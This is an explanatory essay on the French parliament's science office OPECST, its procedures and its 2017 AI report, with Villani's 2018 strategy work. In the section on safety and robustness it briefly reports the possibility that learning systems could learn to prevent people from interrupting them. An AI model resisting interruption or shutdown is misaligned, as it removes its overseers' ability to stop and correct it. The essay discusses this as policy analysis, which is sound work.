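# OPECST, the French parliament's science and technology office, on artificial intelligence

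## What the Office is and how it produces a report

The Office parlementaire d'évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques (OPECST, or "the Office") is a joint body of the two chambers of the French parliament, the National Assembly and the Senate. Its 36 members are deputies and senators who study what a technology can do and what its consequences may be, and report to their colleagues. Specialists call this work technology assessment. Over four decades the Office has covered nuclear waste, genetically modified crops and mobile phones. It has also examined artificial intelligence several times, above all in a 2017 report, a 2024 report on generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or code) and a public hearing in April 2026.

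### Why Parliament wanted its own assessors

In the early 1980s, French members of parliament were debating the nuclear and space programmes and a state plan for a national cable network. They found that they had no independent way to judge the government's decisions, according to *L'Office parlementaire d'évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques*, a September 2023 fact sheet from the Assemblée nationale.

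Parliament's main grievance was over nuclear power. France was coming to rely on it for nearly 80% of its electricity, yet members could neither legislate on it nor effectively supervise it, writes the political scientist Pierre Delvenne (2019), in *Analyse socio-institutionnelle de l’Office parlementaire d’évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques (OPECST)*. Proposals for an office had failed in 1976, 1978 and 1981 because the government controlled the parliamentary agenda and never let them be debated. The left's victory in 1981 changed that. In May 1982, Noé, Bœuf and colleagues put forward a Socialist bill in the Senate, *Proposition de loi tendant à la création d'un office parlementaire d'évaluation* (1982), and the Socialist deputy Robert Chapuis championed the idea in the Assembly. Both chambers voted unanimously for what became the law of 8 July 1983. Their model was the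 Office of Technology Assessment, which the US Congress had set up in 1972, and France was the first European country to copy it.

Researchers disagree about what the Office's founders wanted. Schultz and Molinié argue in their socio-historical study, *Entre évaluation technologique et conseil scientifique* (2021), that the founders clearly wanted a counterweight to the government and to organisations such as the electricity industry. Delvenne doubts that they wanted a counterweight to the government, because a French government usually acts together with its parliamentary majority. Parliament as a whole therefore had little desire to confront the executive, and the main divide was between majority and opposition. If Delvenne is right, there is no reason to expect the Office to act as an opponent of the government of the day.

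Chapuis worried instead that the new body might become "a committee of experts" claiming to act in Parliament's name. The Office's design addresses this by admitting only elected members.

### Members, president and scientific council

The Office's legal basis is article 6 ter of the *Ordonnance n° 58-1100 du 17 novembre 1958*, which governs how the two chambers work. Under that article, its mission is "to inform Parliament of the consequences of scientific and technological choices", in particular "to enlighten its decisions". To that end it "collects information, carries out study programmes and makes assessments".

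Eighteen deputies and eighteen senators sit on the Office, in proportion to the strength of the political groups in each chamber. The Sénat's *Proposition de loi portant création d'une délégation parlementaire* (1983), the version that senators adopted three weeks before the final law, provided for only eight of each, with substitutes. The presidency alternates between the chambers every three years, and the first vice-president must come from the other chamber. The Office's bureau consists of these two and six other vice-presidents, three deputies and three senators, according to the OPECST minutes of the 2024–2025 session.

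A scientific council of 24 outside experts, appointed for three years, advises the Office's members. OPECST's *Composition du conseil scientifique 2024-2026* lists Daniel Andler, a mathematician and philosopher, among the experts. Rapporteurs often consult the council members closest to their subject, but the council neither signs reports nor votes on them. Schultz and Molinié note that the council's members come mainly from the experimental sciences.

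### How a study runs

A full study starts with a referral (*saisine*), a formal request from a standing or special committee or from the Bureau (governing board) of either chamber. The Bureau may act on its own initiative or at the request of a political group's president, sixty deputies or forty senators. About half of the referrals have come from committees and half from Bureaus. The study of generative AI came from a joint referral by the two chambers in 2023. Outsiders cannot make referrals, and the Office cannot start a major study on its own initiative. Some laws also require the Office to evaluate how they are working, as it did this year for the 2021 bioethics law (Sénat, 2026).

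The Office then names rapporteurs, the members who will lead the study and sign the report. It usually picks two and tries to pair a deputy with a senator, a woman with a man, and a member of the majority with a member of the opposition.

The rapporteurs begin with a feasibility study. They review what is known, identify lines of inquiry, and estimate whether they can get useful results in time and what the work will cost. The other members discuss the study and may change the scope or, very rarely, drop the subject. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, a 2012 survey by the European network of such offices, mentions a study of biofuels that grew at this stage to cover non-food farm products in general.

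The rapporteurs then spend months interviewing scientists, officials, companies and associations, and visiting sites in France and abroad. They may set up a steering group of specialists or hire consultants for particular points. They may also hold some interviews as public hearings, open to the press, and annex the transcript to the report.

The rapporteurs have considerable powers on paper. They can inspect any body that depends on the state and demand its internal documents, except on defence and state security. In 2011, two rapporteurs made unannounced visits to nuclear power stations. If the Office meets obstruction, it can ask the chamber that made the referral for the powers of a committee of inquiry, for up to six months. Witnesses must then appear and testify under oath, or face up to two years in prison and a fine of €7,500. The Office has never asked for these powers, which OPECST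 (2023) attributes to its well-established natural authority. That may be fair for nuclear power, where the main players belong to the state, but it is less reassuring for AI, because the inspection power does not cover private companies. A rapporteur who wants to know how a company trains or tests a model depends on what the company chooses to reveal.

At the end of a study, the rapporteurs present their conclusions and recommendations at a meeting of the Office, which votes on whether to publish. On 27 November 2025, for example, the members examined a report by the deputy Joël Bruneau and the senator Patrick Chaize on the technology of France's changing energy mix, which the Assembly's economic affairs committee had requested (OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 216* (2025)). The Office's work is confidential until it decides otherwise, and before publishing, it must ask whoever made the referral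 for their opinion.

### Reports, notes and hearings

The process takes six to eighteen months and produces a report of several hundred pages. By mid-2023 the Office had published about 240 reports of all kinds. It also has two quicker formats.

The scientific note (*note scientifique*), a format that dates from 2018, sums up the state of knowledge on one subject in four pages, plus annexes. The Office published 33 of them in the 2017–2022 parliament. The Assemblée nationale says a note takes four to eight weeks, while Schultz and Molinié, who followed the Office's work at first hand, say it takes three to six months and a few dozen interviews. No referral is needed. Members, the scientific council or the staff can suggest a note, and the president and first vice-president approve it.

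The Office can also hold a public hearing (*audition publique*) on a topical question without a referral, and it can arrange one in under a month. It questions researchers, public authorities and associations together, in a live broadcast. The members who chaired the hearing later present their conclusions to the other members, and the Office publishes these with the transcript. The chairs of a November 2017 hearing on the algorithm that assigned school-leavers to university places were due to present their conclusions twelve weeks later, according to the Journal officiel's *Office parlementaire d'évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques* (2018). A hearing deserves less weight than a full report because its conclusions depend so much on who was invited.

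None of these documents has legal force. The Office takes no direct part in making law, and neither the government nor Parliament has to follow its recommendations or even reply to them. In February 2017 the National Assembly passed a non-binding resolution asking for a formal opinion from the Office on every bill that involves scientific or technological choices. Bills that members introduce themselves receive the least evaluation. They need no impact study, and a paper on the website of the think tank Terra Nova finds that hardly any other evaluation takes its place.

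### Politicians as authors

At OPECST, an elected politician leads the study, interprets the evidence and signs the report, whereas most of Europe's technology assessment offices leave the analysis to experts. This arrangement accounts for much of what is good and bad in the Office's reports, so any assessment of its work on AI has to start there.

The Office first tried something closer to the expert model. For its opening report, on acid rain, in 1985, it compiled expert opinions into an enormous volume meant to be "as objective as possible", and left the rapporteur to ask questions and write the conclusions. Members of parliament found the volume unusable, and Delvenne reports that some of the experts turned out to have been trying to steer the decision. The Office therefore gave control to the rapporteurs. These two problems are a better argument for the French model than those the Office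 makes in its brochures.

Another advantage is that politicians can make political recommendations without embarrassment, which expert offices often find hard. A rapporteur who has spent a year on a subject also stays in Parliament afterwards to argue for the conclusions. The Office has also been willing to contradict fashionable opinion. In 2002, some of its rapporteurs disputed the health fears about mobile phones, and others called for drastically stronger climate policy.

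The Office's members vote to authorise a report's publication, and the Office is proud that these cross-party votes are usually unanimous. A deputy and a senator from opposing camps signing the same text does have some value. But members can vote to publish a colleague's report while disagreeing with half of it, and Schultz and Molinié also think that these votes commit the members to rather little collectively. A unanimous vote on an AI report is therefore weak evidence that all 36 members share the report's view of AI.

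Accounts differ on how much of each report the politicians write. Delvenne says that they do the drafting. Schultz and Molinié, one of whom spent six months in the Office as an intern, saw a parliamentary official turn the interviews and documents into a draft, work they call essential and invisible from outside. Most of these officials trained in law or political science. The rapporteur probably contributes the choice of questions, the judgements and the recommendations.

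Delvenne estimates that a study takes a rapporteur about a hundred hours of interviews, at half a day a week, and two full weeks of travel, on top of an ordinary parliamentary workload. That is a heavy load for a sitting senator, but little time to learn a technical field from scratch. Rapporteurs volunteer and are not selected for their training. Delvenne concludes that their opinions should not be treated as independent scientific analysis and are better read as the reaction of political actors to a problem that was new to them.

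This is a little harsh on the membership as a whole. Schultz and Molinié found that 48% of the deputies and 36% of the senators who had served on the Office had worked in a scientific or technical profession, with engineers, academics and doctors well represented. Still, only a little over a third of all members had ever been rapporteur, and a handful of members did most of the work. The biochemist Jean-Yves Le Déaut, a member from 1986 to 2017, signed 31 reports. Some of the sharpest criticism came from Cédric Villani, the mathematician who joined the Office in 2017 and later presided over it. He wrote in an internal note that its members' lack of scientific specialisation cast doubt on its scientific legitimacy. In a 2019 book, he added that it needed a few full-time professional scientists. After his arrival, the Office took on three advisers with doctorates.

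The other criticism is that the Office is too close to the scientific establishment. It has a partnership with the Académie des sciences and awards an annual prize with INSERM, the national medical research institute, and its members sit on the boards of public scientific bodies. Schultz and Molinié describe it as a spokesman for French research in Parliament that involves civil society only occasionally. Its only citizens' conference, in 1998, was on genetically modified organisms. The steering committee consisted only of experts, and almost no members of parliament took part. This closeness could matter a good deal on AI, because if the leading figures in French research consider a risk remote, a rapporteur with a hundred hours to spend may never hear from anyone who disagrees.

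### How other parliaments do it

EPTA's *Office Parlementaire d´Evaluation des Choix Scientifiques et Technologiques (OPECST)*, the network's profile of its French member, stresses that members of parliament alone decide whether a subject is worth a study. Politicians also have the main say over subjects in Britain, Germany and the European Parliament, but France differs in who writes the reports. Delvenne, following earlier classifications, groups France with Greece, Italy and Finland, where a parliamentary committee does the assessing, and places the other three in a group whose offices have experts on staff.

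At Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), staff advisers and visiting doctoral students write short briefings on subjects that a board of MPs, peers and outside scientists approves. In October 2020 POST published one on interpretable machine learning, which concerns how far people can understand why an AI system produced a given output. In Germany the Bundestag's research committee chooses the subjects, and researchers from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology run the assessment office (TAB) and write its studies. They had published a paper on ChatGPT by April 2023, about five months after the chatbot's release, and EPTA now lists a German project on AI agents. At the European Parliament a panel of members, known as STOA, chooses the subjects and outside researchers do most of the writing. A team at the University of the West of England produced STOA's March 2020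 study of the ethics of AI.

The French scientific notes are modelled on the British briefings in length and speed, but a member of the Office serves as rapporteur for each note and presents it in a short video once the Office has adopted it.

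## The 2017 report and its view of superintelligence

The Office's first general study of AI began on 29 February 2016 with a referral from the Senate's economic affairs committee. Two weeks later, AlphaGo, a program from the Google subsidiary DeepMind, completed a four-to-one victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol, which made it clear that the subject was timely. The Office's study produced de Ganay and Gillot's *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (2017), which called for AI that is controlled, useful and demystified. The two rapporteurs used "demystified" largely to mean free of the fear of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in every intellectual field. They granted that superintelligence might come one day but called the idea of its coming soon pure fantasy.

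### Six months of inquiry

On 18 May 2016 the Office appointed as rapporteurs Claude de Ganay, a deputy for the conservative party Les Républicains, and Dominique Gillot, a Socialist senator. The Office often pairs rapporteurs from opposing camps. They presented their feasibility study on 28 June. Interviews started in September and had to stop at the end of February 2017 because of the elections, which left little more than six months. The rapporteurs called the work exploratory.

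The rapporteurs had so little time that they had to narrow their inquiry. Of nine possible lines of inquiry, they kept public research, private research, and the philosophical, legal and educational questions. They treated economics as secondary, left medicine for a later report and dropped military uses, partly because they expected to learn very little about them. Ethics was meant to connect the remaining topics, and it also spared the rapporteurs from drafting binding rules, which they feared would slow innovation. At the end of the inquiry, they wrote that they were "still" not convinced that legislation was urgent, which suggests that they had held this view from the start.

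On 19 January 2017, the rapporteurs held a day of public hearings in the Senate with the junior minister for digital affairs, researchers, entrepreneurs and staff from Google and Facebook. More than 97,000 people watched live on Facebook, a record audience for the Senate according to the rapporteurs.

### Meetings with the worried

De Ganay and Gillot met many people who took the risk from superintelligence seriously. In December 2016 they visited Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival, and met the researchers Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Miles Brundage. They write that they also met the institute's founder, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), though their list of people seen at Oxford omits him. At Cambridge they visited the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

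In January 2017 OPECST's rapporteurs travelled to the United States, where they visited the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit near Boston that funds AI safety research, and OpenAI, then a non-profit barely a year old. At Berkeley they met Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook. In Paris they had already interviewed Cédric Sauviat, president of a French association against AI that wants a worldwide legal ban on AI research.

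The report sets out very few of these arguments. The rapporteurs found Sauviat's case well constructed but excessive or even unfounded, and treated his association as a symptom of public anxiety. Armstrong gets half a sentence, which says that strong AI might arrive sooner than expected. Bostrom's book appears in a footnote and in the bibliography, but the chapter on superintelligence never explains the book's reasoning. When Gillot presented the report to the Office, she quoted Bostrom only on people's habit of no longer calling a technique AI once it works.

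The rapporteurs gave a long account of British and American ethics initiatives. They reprinted all 23 of the Asilomar principles, which a Future of Life Institute conference in California had adopted in January 2017. The nineteenth principle advises against making assumptions about the upper limits of future AI while experts disagree. The report was hasty in places. De Ganay and Gillot describe the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as a Berkeley university body founded in 2016 and led by Russell, but it is an independent organisation founded in 2000.

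The report also questioned why Elon Musk and the big American technology companies were funding so much work on ethics. It suggested that they might want to divert attention from present problems such as personal data and privacy, but it left the question open and gave the companies the benefit of the doubt. The suspicion was reasonable for Google or Facebook, which had data practices to defend. It applies much less well to Oxford philosophers, and a funder's motives do not determine whether a risk is real.

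### The fifteen proposals

The 15 proposals are grouped under the three adjectives in the report's title. For a controlled AI, the rapporteurs want legal restraint, a charter, ethics teaching for specialised students, a national ethics institute and retraining for workers (nos. 1–5). For a useful AI, they want more basic and public research, European industrial champions modelled on Airbus, investment in socially beneficial applications, more courses and a centre of excellence, national prize competitions, and more women and minorities in the field (6–11). To demystify AI, they propose computing lessons in schools, publicity campaigns, public education about its practical consequences, and vigilance about alarmist portrayals (12–15).

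Proposal 1 is to avoid heavy legal constraints on AI research and to make any rules European or international. De Ganay and Gillot argue that France has excellent researchers and would become uncompetitive if it restricted them, and that restricting research in advance, through a broad use of the precautionary principle, is contrary to the scientific spirit. They add that strict measures would raise the cost of compliance and of bringing products to market. This last argument is about selling AI, which the proposal fails to separate from research. One could leave laboratories entirely free and still want strict rules for a system that screens job applicants.

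The charter (no. 2) would codify good practice for safe, transparent and fair algorithms and robots. People should always know whether they are dealing with a machine. Engineers should build in "red buttons" for switching systems off, and logs like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators can trace a failure to the decisions that caused it. Where two technologies perform equally well, the transparent one should be preferred. The rapporteurs acknowledge that a sudden shutdown can itself do harm, and that developers may be unable to meet these demands at all. The roboticist Raja Chatila told them that by the time anyone needs the red button it is already too late, so operators must watch the system constantly for early signs of trouble. These are still good things to want from an AI system, but a charter of good practice is not binding.

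Proposal 4 would have a national institute lead public debate on the ethics of AI. A law had just given France's data protection authority, the CNIL, a similar task, but the rapporteurs wanted something broader, open to social scientists and associations as well as AI researchers. The institute could also coordinate research into explaining what algorithms do. The rapporteurs did not want the state to be the institute's only funder. They suggested contributions from companies such as those in the Partnership on AI, a body founded in 2016 by Google, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon, the same companies they suspected of a smokescreen. They repeated the suggestion under proposals 8, 11, 13 and 14, but never explained how an institute would stay independent of its donors.

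The proposal for a centre of excellence (no. 9) addresses the loss of graduates abroad. Stéphane Mallat, a mathematician at the École normale supérieure, had told the rapporteurs that almost all graduates of its specialised master's courses left France as soon as they finished. France already offered 138 courses a year in AI or related techniques and 16 more or less specialised master's degrees, but the rapporteurs thought it lacked a place as visible as those they had toured in Britain, Switzerland and the United States. They proposed one to three interdisciplinary centres, not necessarily each on a single site, which would build on existing strengths such as the computing institute Inria. If that proved impossible, the state should at least coordinate the existing teams. They thought the government's own plan, France IA, had come too late to be included in the national research strategies.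 A centre would train more people but would not by itself raise salaries, which the rapporteurs identify as the main reason graduates leave.

In proposal 15, the rapporteurs call for vigilance about "spectacular and alarmist" uses of the idea of AI. They insist on freedom of expression and propose mild measures: checks on advertising, a non-binding code for companies that use "AI" as a sales pitch, and an effort to interest journalism schools in balanced coverage. The first two would restrain companies that oversell AI, which is sensible but has little to do with alarm. Proposal 13, the publicity campaign, is a problem because its message would be more confident than the report's analysis supports. The rapporteurs want the public to hear that strong AI "remains unlikely", but a few pages earlier they say only that nobody can scientifically establish when it will come.

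### Bias, black boxes and loss of control

The rapporteurs are at their best on problems that already existed in 2017. They explain that a system trained on data reproduces any discrimination the data contain, often unnoticed unless researchers look for it. They blame the data more than the algorithms, which slightly understates the designers' responsibility, because the problem they describe in their own pages on filter bubbles comes from the selection rule itself. That rule shows each user more of what suits them, which narrows or even manipulates their view of the world. The rapporteurs rightly saw this as a bigger matter than false news, but asked the authorities only for more vigilance.

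De Ganay and Gillot also acknowledged that nobody had a satisfactory theory of why deep learning, the use of many-layered artificial neural networks, gave excellent results. They called this problem of opacity entirely unsolved and made it a priority for basic research. They praised TransAlgo, an Inria platform for assessing the transparency of algorithms, and wanted several teams to work on the problem instead of one.

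The rapporteurs' pages on safety and robustness go further than the rest of the report would suggest. They discuss hacking and also the loss of control of a system that nobody has attacked. Three French researchers were studying how AI systems that neither intend harm nor understand what they are doing could lead to a military crisis. In that scenario, a series of human choices and automatic mechanisms, each harmless alone, become dangerous together. The rapporteurs also note that Google had raised the possibility that learning systems could learn to prevent people from interrupting them. They concluded that it must always be possible to stop an AI system and that the subject needed more research.

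### The open letter of January 2015

In the English summary of *Toward a Controlled, Useful and Demystified Artificial Intelligence*, de Ganay and Gillot (2017) trace the public debate to January 2015, when 700 researchers and entrepreneurs signed an open letter that the Future of Life Institute launched. More than 5,000 others signed within a year. The rapporteurs found "no scientific basis or serious argument" behind the letter's warning of malicious misuse and danger, but held that it had fed irrational fears.

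This is hard to accept given the evidence they print. They give the letter's title as "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", and in the full report they quote a sentence from it saying that because AI has great potential, it is important to study how society can enjoy the benefits and avoid the pitfalls. Neither predicts that machines will turn malicious, and a call for research needs only a reason to think that the question is open, not proof of danger.

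The institute went on to support 37 research projects, whose subjects, according to De Ganay and Gillot, included AI that can explain its decisions and the alignment of AI with human values. They call for explainable AI themselves in proposal 2. They raise alignment when explaining the scope of their inquiry, where they quote Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook. He expected that in a few decades people would have to work out how to align machines' values with human ones. The rapporteurs comment that the question deserves asking today. Their complaint would fit some of the publicity of those years much better, such as the physicist Stephen Hawking's remark to the BBC that full AI could end the human race.

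### The argument on superintelligence

De Ganay and Gillot define the singularity as the transition from weak AI, built for particular tasks, to strong AI, which equals or exceeds human intelligence in general. They write that it makes no sense to deny that strong AI is possible. They think it is just as unreasonable to call it imminent or predict its date, because nobody can demonstrate such claims scientifically. They therefore conclude that the long-term threat is uncertain and that a threat in the short or medium term is pure fantasy.

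These claims are partly compatible, since someone who cannot date an event may still be sure that it will not happen next year. But that confidence has to come from evidence about what machines can do and how fast they are improving, and "medium term" has to mean some number of years, which the rapporteurs never give.

On superintelligence, the 2017 report mostly criticizes Ray Kurzweil, a futurist at Google who expected machines to rival human intelligence by 2020 and overtake it in 2045. The report calls him the main propagator of the existential risk. This is odd, because it also presents him as an enthusiast. A footnote lists human immortality by 2042 among his forecasts, and a few pages later the report calls him the chief prophet of transhumanism, the movement to improve human nature through technology. Refuting his predicted dates does not answer the people who are worried about superintelligence.

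The rapporteurs needed to answer an argument by the mathematician I. J. Good, but they only quote him as a precursor in another footnote. In 1965 Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better ones, which could do the same in turn, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. The argument depends only on the machine's abilities, so the machine does not have to be conscious.

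The rapporteurs' main philosophical support is the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room, receives Chinese sentences, and follows a book of rules to produce fitting replies. The room seems to understand Chinese to a speaker outside, but the person inside understands none of it. Searle concluded that a program can at most simulate a mind. Whether or not he was right, he assumed from the outset that the room's answers are good. A room that could plan a cyberattack by following rules would be as dangerous to its target as one that understood what it was doing. The rapporteurs miss this because they use "strong AI" in two senses. It means a level of ability in their definition of the singularity, but having genuine mental states in their discussion of Searle.

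Chatila comes close to a better version of this argument. He told them that robots' successes were mostly confined to narrow, well-defined settings because the machines could not build up a general understanding of their surroundings. This claim about ability was a fair description in 2017, but it has proved a poor reason to expect the limits to last. The general-purpose models of 2026 can converse, describe photographs and write software, whatever one thinks about their understanding.

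The report gives much less support for its point about emotion and the body. De Ganay and Gillot assert in a few lines that human intelligence cannot be reduced to calculation and that alarmists forget feelings and bodily intelligence. These might matter for nursing or carpentry, but the argument does not rule out a machine without feelings outdoing people at science or strategy. The rapporteurs had just cited the sociologist Dominique Cardon's warning against projecting human ways of reasoning onto future machines, yet they do this themselves when they demand emotions and a body.

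The rapporteurs' most relevant evidence against superintelligence was AlphaGo's narrowness. They observe that it might be the best Go player ever but could not talk or tell a cat from a dog, though any human beginner can do both. That was true of AlphaGo, but a single model can now do both. They also note more than once that people had thought a machine's victory at Go impossible, which was a reason for caution about their own view. They quote LeCun's view that machines would not be truly intelligent until researchers solved unsupervised learning, or learning without labelled examples, which might take years or decades. "We have no idea," he added. Language models have since come to learn most of what they know by predicting unlabelled text. LeCun's admission of ignorance was a better guide than the rapporteurs' dismissal of superintelligence as a "fantasy".

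The idea that humans and machines complement each other finally convinced the rapporteurs. The biologist François Taddéi told them that a human and a computer playing chess together could beat either alone, and they concluded that AI would augment human intelligence rather than compete with it. They cite no match results to support Taddéi's claim. Even if it was true at the time, the human's contribution was bound to shrink as the programs improved, and the rapporteurs themselves mention that free chess software could already beat the greatest champions. A good partnership at chess, where the human decides to play and can stop, is also weak evidence about systems that act without supervision.

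The rapporteurs were right to distrust a forecast for 2020, and it was reasonable to guess, from the evidence available in early 2017, that strong AI was a long way off. But most of their reasons concerned consciousness or likeness to humans, and their reasons about ability described the machines of the time. In their pages on robustness, they describe how machines could cause a disaster without malice or self-understanding, but they did not apply this in discussing superintelligence.

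### The vote

The Office examined the report, one of five in two months, on 14 March 2017. Bruno Sido, its first vice-president, accepted every proposal except the fifth, on the labour market, because he thought social and tax questions belonged to other committees. Gillot had just personally suggested a social security levy on machines that replace workers, which De Ganay opposed as a bad signal to researchers and businesses. Sido also saw no sexism in science that would justify proposal 11. The rapporteurs answered that women were scarce in the field and that algorithms could themselves be biased.

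The most substantial criticism was that the proposals focused too much on France. Senator Fabienne Keller wanted them all to be at least European in scope. Jean-Yves Le Déaut, the Office's president, made a bolder suggestion than any in the report: international supervision through UNESCO. He pointed to the Oviedo Convention, the treaty that forbids genetic changes that a person's descendants would inherit. De Ganay replied that proposals 1, 2 and 7 were already European, and both rapporteurs complained that officials in Brussels had known less about the subject than they did.

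Nobody questioned the pages on superintelligence, even though Gillot spoke more harshly than the report did and blamed catastrophist visions "propagated by ignorant people". The vote was unanimous. The rapporteurs hoped to continue the work in 2017 and 2018, but Le Déaut reminded them that they would first need to be re-elected and receive a new referral. When OPECST examined its 2024 report, it presented that work as an extension of the 2017 report.

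Le Déaut wanted every robot and every machine that uses AI to remain under human control, and he asked the rapporteurs to repeat this in their conclusion. Gillot agreed, but the published conclusion contains no such sentence.

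## Villani, the national AI strategy and narrower studies, 2017–2023

The government was drawing up its own AI plan while de Ganay and Gillot finished their report. On 20 January 2017, the day after the rapporteurs' public hearings in the Senate, the junior ministers for research and digital affairs, Thierry Mandon and Axelle Lemaire, launched "France IA" at a Paris start-up incubator. Seven working groups of researchers and companies had two months to work out what France should aim for. The government announced the resulting plan on 21 March, a week after the Office voted on its own report.

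Under the plan, France would lead a bid for a European research project worth about €1 billion. The government would pay for shared research infrastructure and a programme to attract and keep researchers, and a public-private consortium would find or create an interdisciplinary AI centre. Within five years, public and private investors would put more than €25 million into each of ten French start-ups. Five industries, including cars, health and rail, would write their own AI strategies by the end of 2017.

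De Ganay and Gillot welcomed the plan as an important step, though they regretted that it had missed the ten-year national research strategies. They had also heard that the state might fund computer vision, decision-making, robotics and other subfields separately, which they considered a mistake because AI research was already overspecialised. But the plan's biggest problem was timing, since a presidential election was only weeks away. Emmanuel Macron won in May, and his government commissioned a new report.

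### The Office's president works for the government

Cédric Villani, who wrote that report, had won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 2010 and entered the National Assembly in June 2017 as a member of Macron's party. He already knew the Office from its scientific council. The Office's members elected him president by acclamation on 13 July 2017, as nobody else had stood (OPECST, 2017). By custom he would have to hand over to a senator after the Senate elections that September. By April 2018 the senator Gérard Longuet was president and Villani was first vice-president, a post he still held in September 2019.

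The prime minister, Édouard Philippe, gave Villani six months from 8 September 2017 to advise on a French and European AI strategy. The title page of his report, *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle*, calls this a "parliamentary mission", which is misleading because the report was meant to advise the government, as Villani (2018) writes in his foreword. Four of the six members of his team came from the Conseil national du numérique, which advises the government on digital policy. The Office did not commission the report or vote on it. Villani gave its members a progress report in December 2017 and presented the final version on 5 April 2018, a week after its public launch.

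Longuet told that meeting that the mission showed how the executive and Parliament could use each other's talents. This is true, but the mission also had a drawback, because the Office is supposed to give Parliament its own view of the government's choices, and the Office's best-qualified member had now helped to make one of them.

Villani's report covers data, research, jobs, the environment, ethics and diversity. In it, he asks the state to concentrate on health, transport, the environment and defence. He explained in OPECST's *Présentation, ouverte à la presse, par M. Cédric Villani* (2018) that organisations in these sectors would not share their data unless the state encouraged them to, and he thought data mattered more than software. He had seen a medical study in which the results depended much more on the quality of the database than on the choice of algorithm.

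Villani largely agreed with the 2017 rapporteurs about superintelligence. His introduction refers to the "myth" of the singularity. He told the April meeting that neither the singularity nor AI becoming autonomous was the danger "for now and for a long time". He said all the experts working on these subjects in Europe agreed, as did world authorities such as Yann LeCun. He was more afraid of rising inequality and of deliberate manipulation, citing Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had allegedly influenced voters with targeted messages.

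There was no such consensus. Little more than a year earlier, de Ganay and Gillot had visited institutes at Oxford and Cambridge where researchers were studying this danger. The scenario Villani rejected, in which an AI becomes conscious and sees the destruction of humanity as a condition of its own well-being, was also easy to reject. Like the rapporteurs, he did not address the possibility of a machine that is dangerous because it is capable, whether or not it is conscious.

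He did think that people could lose control in another way, by thoughtlessly letting technology determine what they do or by using it against each other. His report's section on keeping control covers predictive policing and autonomous weapons. He told the April meeting that everyone wanted to ban killer robots but nobody knew how to define them.

Villani's foreword contains a good reason to distrust his "for a long time". He admits that, like many mathematicians who started out in the 1990s, he had deeply underestimated AI and was surprised by its progress in the 2010s.

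### What the strategy owed to the 2017 proposals

Macron announced the national AI strategy on 29 March 2018, at the launch of Villani's report. The strategy came with €1.5 billion of public money for 2018–2022. According to Villani, France IA had proposed the same sum over about ten years, so the new government had doubled the annual amount.

The Office's 2017 report contributed to this process. In his foreword, Villani names it among the "excellent sources" from which his team started, together with the France IA report and studies by the data protection authority (the CNIL) and an employment council. In OPECST's *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d’intelligence artificielle* (2019), Pailhès, who coordinated the strategy across ministries, told the Office that the preparatory work of 2017 had helped the government to act faster. Researchers had already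 discussed whether France needed new institutes, what form they should take and how much computing power they would require. However, he was crediting all of that year's work, including France IA, and not the Office's report alone.

It is much harder to show that any particular proposal had an effect. The best candidate is the "Grands défis", state-funded challenges with a social purpose. The first two, in 2018, were on medical diagnosis and the certification of AI systems, and a third, on automating cybersecurity, followed in 2019. They resemble two of the report's proposals, to direct research money towards socially useful applications and to hold more national prize competitions, for which the rapporteurs' model was DARPA, the US military research agency. Pailhès remarked that the Office's report had already mentioned this approach, and the other proposals received no such acknowledgement.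 However, he did not say that the government had taken the idea from the report, and he was speaking to the Office with de Ganay in the room.

Villani's proposal was similar to the Office's for a national ethics institute. He recommended an independent committee modelled on the Comité consultatif national d'éthique (CCNE), which advises on ethical questions in medicine and the life sciences. By September 2019 the government was preparing an eighteen-month pilot inside the CCNE, which would begin with self-driving vehicles, medical diagnosis and chatbots. Pailhès said that the pilot would explore how to carry out the recommendations of "various reports", presumably including the Office's. De Ganay and Gillot note that, before their report, a trade association had already proposed an ethics committee for robotics and two researchers had suggested one for AI. The Office's institute would lead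 public debate and coordinate research, whereas Villani's committee would mainly give opinions.

The rapporteurs, de Ganay and Gillot, had wanted between one and three centres of excellence, France IA had wanted one, and Villani four to six. The government chose four "3IA" institutes, in Grenoble, Nice, Paris and Toulouse, with Inria coordinating the national research programme. De Ganay and Gillot had named Inria and a Toulouse laboratory among the strengths to build on, but this is weak evidence that they influenced the choice, because an international jury assessed the bids. The jury turned down Saclay, near Paris, although Villani considered it one of the best centres in France.

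The strategy gave public research about €700 million, nearly half of the total. This was €140 million a year, compared with the €100 million, including private money, that Inria's Bertrand Braunschweig had suggested to the rapporteurs. Braunschweig later coordinated the research programme, so at least one of the Office's witnesses was directly involved in the policy. The government also aimed to double the number of new AI doctorates to 500 a year and bought a supercomputer named Jean Zay.

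All this fits the Office's call to strengthen public research, but the government disagreed with it about foreign companies. De Ganay and Gillot had complained that North American and Chinese multinationals were "plundering" French laboratories of their researchers, and had suggested some form of protection. The government instead welcomed new or larger laboratories from Google, Facebook and DeepMind. Pailhès conceded that in March 2018 the government may have seemed to be undermining itself, but argued that if these companies were going to hire French researchers anyway, it was better for them to do so in Paris than in California. The researchers might later start a company, teach or return to public research.

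The strategy fell furthest short on training. Villani had recommended tripling the number of people trained in AI, and the government promised to double it. Eighteen months later, nobody could say how many students there were. The number of AI master's degrees had risen from about eighteen in 2015 to thirty-five in 2018, but Pailhès attributed the increase to students, universities and employers, and part of it came before the strategy. The government was still at the diagnostic stage on adult retraining, which the Office had also proposed.

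Some proposals seem to have had no effect. The recommendations listed at the front of Villani's report do not include a charter for AI and robotics, "red buttons", publicity campaigns, an international AI trade fair or vigilance about alarmist portrayals. After the call for European champions on the model of Airbus, Germany's economy minister began speaking of an "Airbus of AI", but Pailhès admitted that nobody had settled whether this meant a company, a joint project or a request for European money.

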